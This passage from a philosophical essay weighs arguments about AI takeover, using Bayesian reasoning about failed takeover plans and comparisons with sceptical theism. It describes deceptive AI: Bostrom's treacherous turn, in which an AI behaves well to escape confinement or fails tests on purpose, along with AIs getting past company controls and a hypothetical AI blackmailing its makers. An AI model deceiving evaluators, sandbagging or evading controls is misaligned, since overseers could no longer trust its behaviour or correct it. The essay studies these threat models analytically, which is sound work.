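Popper's distinction is all or nothing, but evidence can also make a claim less likely without refuting it. Suppose that a reader, Maya, starts with a 50% probability that a working takeover plan exists. She then asks ten experts to look for one, independently of each other. If a working plan exists, each expert has a chance q of finding one. All ten fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a working plan exists is now

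0.5 × (1 − q)^10 / (0.5 × (1 − q)^10 + 0.5).

This comes to about 26% if q is 10%, about 47% if q is 1%, and still 50% if q is zero. The following table also shows the results for a hundred failures. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance that each expert finds a working plan, if one exists | After 10 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 47% | 27% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

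A claim can therefore be unfalsifiable in Popper's sense and still lose nearly all its probability. Failed plans count as evidence against the claim unless Maya holds that no human could find a working plan.

The experts' failures count for less if their searches overlap. If all ten have the same training and would succeed or fail together, their failures count as one, and with q at 10% Maya's probability falls only to about 47%. Experts can also reject plans that would work. In the 1940s Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US navy's weapons well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. If Maya's experts wrongly reject half the working plans they think of, then q is effectively 5% and ten failures lower her probability to about 37%.

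Most people who defend the takeover claim would divide their confidence between plans that humans can find and plans they can't. Suppose Maya splits her 50% equally, giving 25% to the possibility that humans could find a working plan, with q at 10%, and 25% to the possibility that only a superintelligence could find one. After ten failures, her probability for a human-findable plan drops to about 10%, while her probability that only a superintelligence could find one rises to about 30%. Her total falls to about 40%, and it never falls below a third, however many experts fail.

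A defender of the claim can be right to stay worried after critics have refuted many proposed plans. But the defender should be somewhat less worried than before, and needs reasons other than the plans to justify the remaining worry.

Setting q at zero is sometimes reasonable. If ten amateurs fail to find a win for Stockfish against a grandmaster, their failure shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of Stockfish's ability, because its record shows that it can find wins that amateurs can't. But a superintelligence has no such record against humanity.

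People who set q at zero also have to give up the idea that a convincing plan could support the claim. With q at 10%, Maya knows before the search starts that there is about a 33% chance that some expert will succeed, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 67% chance that all will fail, which would lower it to 26%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 50%, where she started. This average always equals the starting probability, so if one result of a search would make her more confident, another must make her less confident. A storyteller who thinks that a convincing plan should increase readers' fear of AI must therefore accept that the failure of such a plan should reduce it, if only slightly.

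### Ways to make the claim testable

Before anyone discusses plans, the defender could specify how many copies of the AI run and how fast, what computers they can reach, what their operators check, and how much time they have. If a critic then refuted a plan, the defender could propose another one but could not make the AI more powerful. The defender should also define winning. Barnett complained in 2024 that comparisons with the chess engine Stockfish leave this unclear, since an AI might "win" by killing everyone or by ending up with more resources than people have. Failing to find a working plan would still not prove that none exists, but the two sides could agree in advance who will search for one, for how long, and how much a failure should count against the claim.

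Defenders could also state what weaker AIs should be able to do. Popper allowed that existential claims can be useful in science when they come with a testable theory. His example was the element with atomic number 72, hafnium, which chemists had sought in vain and found only after Niels Bohr's theory predicted its properties. Similarly, someone who expects skill at strategy to rise far above the human level, as skill at Go did, could predict that AIs will beat professional negotiators by a certain date and that their lead will grow with each new model. If the lead stopped growing while the same models kept improving at mathematics, that would suggest there is little room above human skill in negotiation.

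A weakness of a test like this is that an AI might hide how good it is. The person making the prediction should say beforehand how they will check for this. If they raise the concern only after a disappointing result, they are doing what the defender does in step 3.

Scenarios with dates are easier to grade. *AI 2027* invites readers to say where its story first goes wrong, and the period it is most confident about ends in December 2026. How much a correct prediction should count depends on what critics expected. If *AI 2027* gave an event an 80% chance and its critics gave it 20%, the event happening should multiply a neutral reader's odds in favor of the scenario's view by four. If both gave it 80%, the odds shouldn't change. Even a perfect score for 2026 would mainly support the scenario's views about trends in AI, because Agent-4 doesn't begin scheming until 2027.

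Betting on the outcome runs into practical problems. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay, two readers tried to agree on a bet about how soon AI would transform the world. The first pointed out that money would be useless to a winner who was dead or surrounded by limitless wealth, so the second would have to pay up front and receive a larger sum in the mid-2030s if nothing drastic had happened. The second reader put the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1%, but the chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at about 25%. On those figures, the result of the bet would depend mostly on whether the first reader repaid the money.

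Sceptics can make testable claims as well. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggests that an AI company could publicly state what it can do to control its AIs, clearly enough that nobody could deny a failure. The post calls this extremely unrealistic at present, because a company would have nothing to gain. But a single AI getting past the controls would refute a claim such as "no AI we have trained can get past these controls", and testers could test it with AIs too weak to do much harm. If the controls held, that would be good evidence about the AIs tested and weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find a way past them that the weaker AIs had missed.

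## If its plans are unknowable, can we know they would be harmful?

Sceptics can accept that humans couldn't foresee a superintelligence's plans, and use this to argue against stories that warn of harm. If nobody can say what the machine would do, how can anyone say that it would do harm? It might cure every disease by means that no human could have written. The storyteller seems to have to give up either the claim that the plans are unknowable or the warning that they would be harmful.

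Philosophers of religion know this problem well, because many believers hold that God's plans are both beyond human understanding and good. Barnett and his co-authors compared Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology as a criticism. But philosophers have spent decades working out what an appeal to unknowable plans can support and what problems it creates, and much of their work also applies to superintelligence.

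### Reasons that nobody can see

The argument from evil assumes that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. People who think hard about the fawn can't find any good that required its suffering. Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, which would mean such a God probably doesn't exist.

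Sceptical theism is the view that Rowe's conclusion doesn't follow, because people's failure to see God's reasons is no evidence that he has none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Skeptical Theism*, Perrine traces the modern version to a 1984 paper by Stephen Wykstra. Wykstra calls Rowe's step from seeing no reasons to there being none a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see.

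Perrine illustrates Wykstra's objection with a doctor who drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and announces that it is free of bacteria. The doctor has no grounds for saying so, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Roughly, not seeing something is evidence that it is absent only if you would probably have seen it if it were there. Sceptical theists think that a mind as far above ours as God's would often have reasons we couldn't detect.

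Critics argue that this humility is hard to limit. If God can have unseen reasons for letting a fawn burn, he can also have unseen reasons for lying, so believers can no longer rely on a revealed promise of eternal life. Believers who see a suffering child must also wonder whether some unseen good requires the suffering. Some sceptical theists reply that God has commanded people to help. Critics answer that the same humility makes it hard to know what God has commanded.

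Wilks (2009) points out in *Skeptical Theism and Empirical Unfalsifiability* that an "unknown strategy" can explain away any evidence against any claim about God. Someone who believes that God wants as many pink elephants as possible can say that having none now is part of an unknown strategy for having more later. Objecting that such a strategy is improbable doesn't help, since God could have unknown reasons for choosing it. Wilks argues that sceptical theists, though they don't share this belief, can't consistently call the defence unreasonable.

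Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, illustrates the problem with someone who is 90% confident that God exists. She thinks the evils we observe had a one-in-ten chance of occurring if he doesn't exist and a one-in-a-thousand chance if he does. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to about 8%. A sceptical theist can reject this result by saying that nobody can estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure. But if that figure could be anything from 0 to 1, the believer's confidence could be anything from 0 to about 99%, and Climenhaga concludes that the believer should be agnostic. Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, argues that believers can't avoid this conclusion by claiming ignorance only about individual evils, such as the fawn's death, because ignorance about each one leads to ignorance about them all.

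### The treacherous turn

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher finds the same structure in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He is sympathetic to Bostrom and says he wants to "debug" the argument.

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, could have almost any goal, and would probably seek resources that people need. Critics suggest keeping an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI would behave well to get out, and would show its real goals only once it was too strong to stop. He calls this the treacherous turn. Such an AI could also fail hard tests on purpose to seem less capable.

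*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses King Lear to illustrate the problem. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him. The two eldest make extravagant speeches and later turn on him. Lear can't use this test to distinguish love from ambition because it rewards anyone willing to say the right thing.

Danaher observes that Rowe infers that some suffering is pointless because it seems so, just as the testers infer that an AI is safe because it seems so. Sceptical theists and Bostrom both reject this kind of inference by appealing to a mind far greater than ours. Danaher thinks this creates a problem for Bostrom too. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one might already be doing so, and Danaher wonders whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson is. He sees two ways to respond and doesn't choose between them. One is to dismiss the treacherous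 turn as absurd, like the philosopher David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and go on trusting careful tests. The other is to accept it and worry even more than Bostrom does, perhaps to the point of stopping AI research altogether.

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, objected that people knew enough about how existing systems worked to be confident that none was hiding anything. In a summary of his paper written for IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher conceded the point but doubted that anyone would know what to look for in a future AI. Sotala's objection is less reassuring today, because engineers know much less about how a large language model reaches its answers than they knew about how Watson did.

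The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom, though. Unlike the sun, which doesn't rise to win people's trust, an unfriendly AI that wants to get out has a reason to pass its tests, though it may not be able to. Good behaviour is evidence of safety to the extent that an unsafe AI would have behaved worse, which is Wykstra's point about the needle. An AI too weak to recognise a test would probably give itself away, but a superintelligence might not. People can therefore take the treacherous turn seriously without suspecting every machine. They need to know how good a particular AI is at deceiving people, understanding its own situation and planning ahead. Current systems already show these abilities, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

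Later comparisons between AI and God have tended to ask other questions. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, considers what it would mean for debates about God as creator if humans created a superhuman mind. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) is closer to Danaher's subject. It discusses whether an advanced AI could work out why God permits evil, and argues that the AI would probably be just as opaque to us as the world God made, so people would have two alien intelligences to interpret instead of one.

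### From the AI's motives to its strategy

Danaher's paper is about an AI's goals, while the claim that no human could write a superintelligence's plan is about how it would achieve its goals. The table compares the arguments.

| Argument | What people observe | What they infer | Why the inference may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From evil | Nobody can find a reason for the fawn's suffering | There is no reason | God could have reasons that people can't see |
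| From safety tests | The AI behaves well | Its goals are harmless | An AI with harmful goals might behave well too |
| From failed takeover plans | Critics find a flaw in every proposed plan | No plan would work | A superintelligence could find plans that people can't |

The argument about takeover plans is closer to Rowe's than the argument about tests is, because in both Rowe's argument and this one, people look for something, fail to find it and conclude that it doesn't exist. Wykstra's objection then becomes a question about how likely people would be to find a working plan if one existed, which is the probability Maya needed when her ten experts failed.

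An AI's plans can be unforeseeable without any deception. The AI only has to plan better than people do. It doesn't have to hide a harmful goal, as it would in a treacherous turn. A benevolent superintelligence would also have plans we couldn't foresee, such as a cure for a disease that might surprise every doctor.

If people can't list an AI's plans, they don't know what it can do, but that is no reason to think the plans are harmful. Not knowing what the AI wants is a different problem, which arises when tests can't reveal its motives. This distinction is a problem for any storyteller who treats the mystery itself as the threat.

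### Knowing the end without the means

The storyteller's best reply is that people can know what an agent is trying to achieve without knowing how it will do so. Perrine mentions a chess novice who can't see the point of a grandmaster's moves but knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. Anna had this kind of uncertainty, called Vingean uncertainty, about Deep Blue.

Sceptical theists need a similar distinction. *On what god would do* (Lovering, 2009) distinguishes broad scepticism about what God would do from a narrow kind. Sceptical theists want the narrow kind, which would cover God's reasons for allowing evil and leave their other beliefs alone, but Wilks doubts that they can find a principled place to stop. The storyteller can draw the line more easily, because Vinge's Principle concerns an agent's choice of actions and not its goals. There are also independent grounds for the principle.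 This matters because, as Perrine's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if people protect a hypothesis by adding claims that they have no other reason to accept, the result may be too implausible to believe.

The storyteller loses this advantage by using unknown strategies to protect a claim about the AI's *goals*. A pessimist can say that an AI that spends ten years curing diseases is following an unknown strategy for taking over, and an optimist can say that an AI that blackmails its makers is following an unknown strategy for helping them. Either can explain away any behavior this way.

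The calculation about Claude's public proof shows that the pessimist gains little from ignorance of an AI's strategy. It began with a 10% chance that Claude was hostile, and the proof lowered this by an amount that depended on how likely a hostile Claude was to publish. If nobody can estimate that likelihood, then by Climenhaga's reasoning the result could be anything from 0 to 10%. Ignorance can stop an AI's good behaviour from reassuring anyone, but it can't raise the probability of hostility above the initial 10%, which needs some other justification.

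### Where the goal comes from

The rules of chess set the players' goal, and the argument from evil sets God's by defining him as perfectly good. We have no similar way to know what an AI's goal will be, and the two sides disagree about it. A storyteller who compares a superintelligence to Deep Blue is assuming that it will be our opponent.

The usual answer is that the exact goal doesn't matter, because many goals require the same resources. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasises that this machine has no ill will. It takes what people need because letting them keep it would make a proof less likely. A machine can therefore oppose humanity just by having a goal that conflicts with what people need.

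But this answer is partly a prediction about methods. Someone who insists that a superintelligence's methods would be as unimaginable as an air conditioner was in the tenth century can't also be sure that they would use up the Earth. Perhaps it would find the proof in an afternoon on the computers it already had. The storyteller can make the more modest prediction that extra energy and computing power help with almost any large task. That is reasonable, but it means the storyteller should stop saying that the AI's plans are completely unknowable.

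AI Impacts also questions how many AIs would want everything they could get. The argument works for many utility maximisers, agents that always choose whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. But even a maximiser's goal might be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. Other useful systems might not maximise anything. A robot that followed a huge number of simple rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidier. Similarly, an AI could try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a manager does, without inventing nanotechnology to control people's brains. However, companies have a reason to want AIs that find their own routes to a goal, since this saves people the work of devising a strategy.

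Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI could have almost any goal, also doesn't settle whether a superintelligence's plans would be harmful. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses it against people who expect a superintelligence to be benevolent because humans became kinder as they became more advanced. The thesis does imply that intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, but it doesn't make hostility likely, because it covers which goals are possible and not how common they would be. Danaher has some sympathy for the benevolent view, and suggests that if there are moral truths, a more intelligent mind is more likely to discover them and act on them. But a mind could discover them without acting on them, just as a swindler can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) leaves part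 of this dispute open and suggests that the answer may depend on how people design the AI.

Training might also give AIs goals close to human ones. AI Impacts points out that programs trained on photographs produce convincing human faces and almost never leave out the nose, so an AI might learn human values just as well. It says the main reason for doubt is that an AI might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its trainers want. That would again make a treacherous turn possible, and it raises the question of what evidence could reveal an AI's goals.

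Wielenberg argues in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* that God's word is doubtful because of the amount of unexplained evil in the world and what he considers the Christian God's record of deceiving people about the future, not because of sceptical theism. Distrust of an AI can likewise rest on a record, such as how often similar AIs have deceived people, rather than on our inability to follow its thinking. Bad behaviour is the more informative part of such a record, because even a hostile AI has a reason to behave well, while a harmless one has little reason to lie to its makers.

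### Two claims that need separate support

The prediction that a superintelligence would destroy us in a way nobody could foresee contains two claims. The first is that it would oppose us. The second is that, if it did, it would win by means we cannot foresee.

Doubts about an AI's motives do not affect the first claim. Vinge's Principle supports the part about unforeseeable means, but the part about winning still depends on the AI's superiority at strategy, how much room there is for skill above the human level, and the starting position. The principle does not support the second claim, which needs evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals and whether those goals would lead it to take what people need. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have written about how humanity might survive powerful AI, argue for the second claim separately. In a reply to their critics,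 they list the prospect that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours as one of several challenges to the hope of aligning them.

Suppose one reader gives a superintelligence a 10% chance of opposing us and a 95% chance of winning if it did. A second reader reverses the two figures. Both put the chance of a takeover at 9.5%, but the first would learn most from research into AIs' goals, and the second from research into whether people could stop a hostile AI.

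Even if nobody can know that a superintelligence's plans would be harmful, this is not a reason to feel safe. Danaher suggests that, with so much at stake, even a 5 or 10% risk may be enough to take seriously. A forager who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous has a good reason not to eat it. But she can easily skip the mushroom if she has other food, and people who expect AI to cure diseases would say that humanity can't so easily do without AI.
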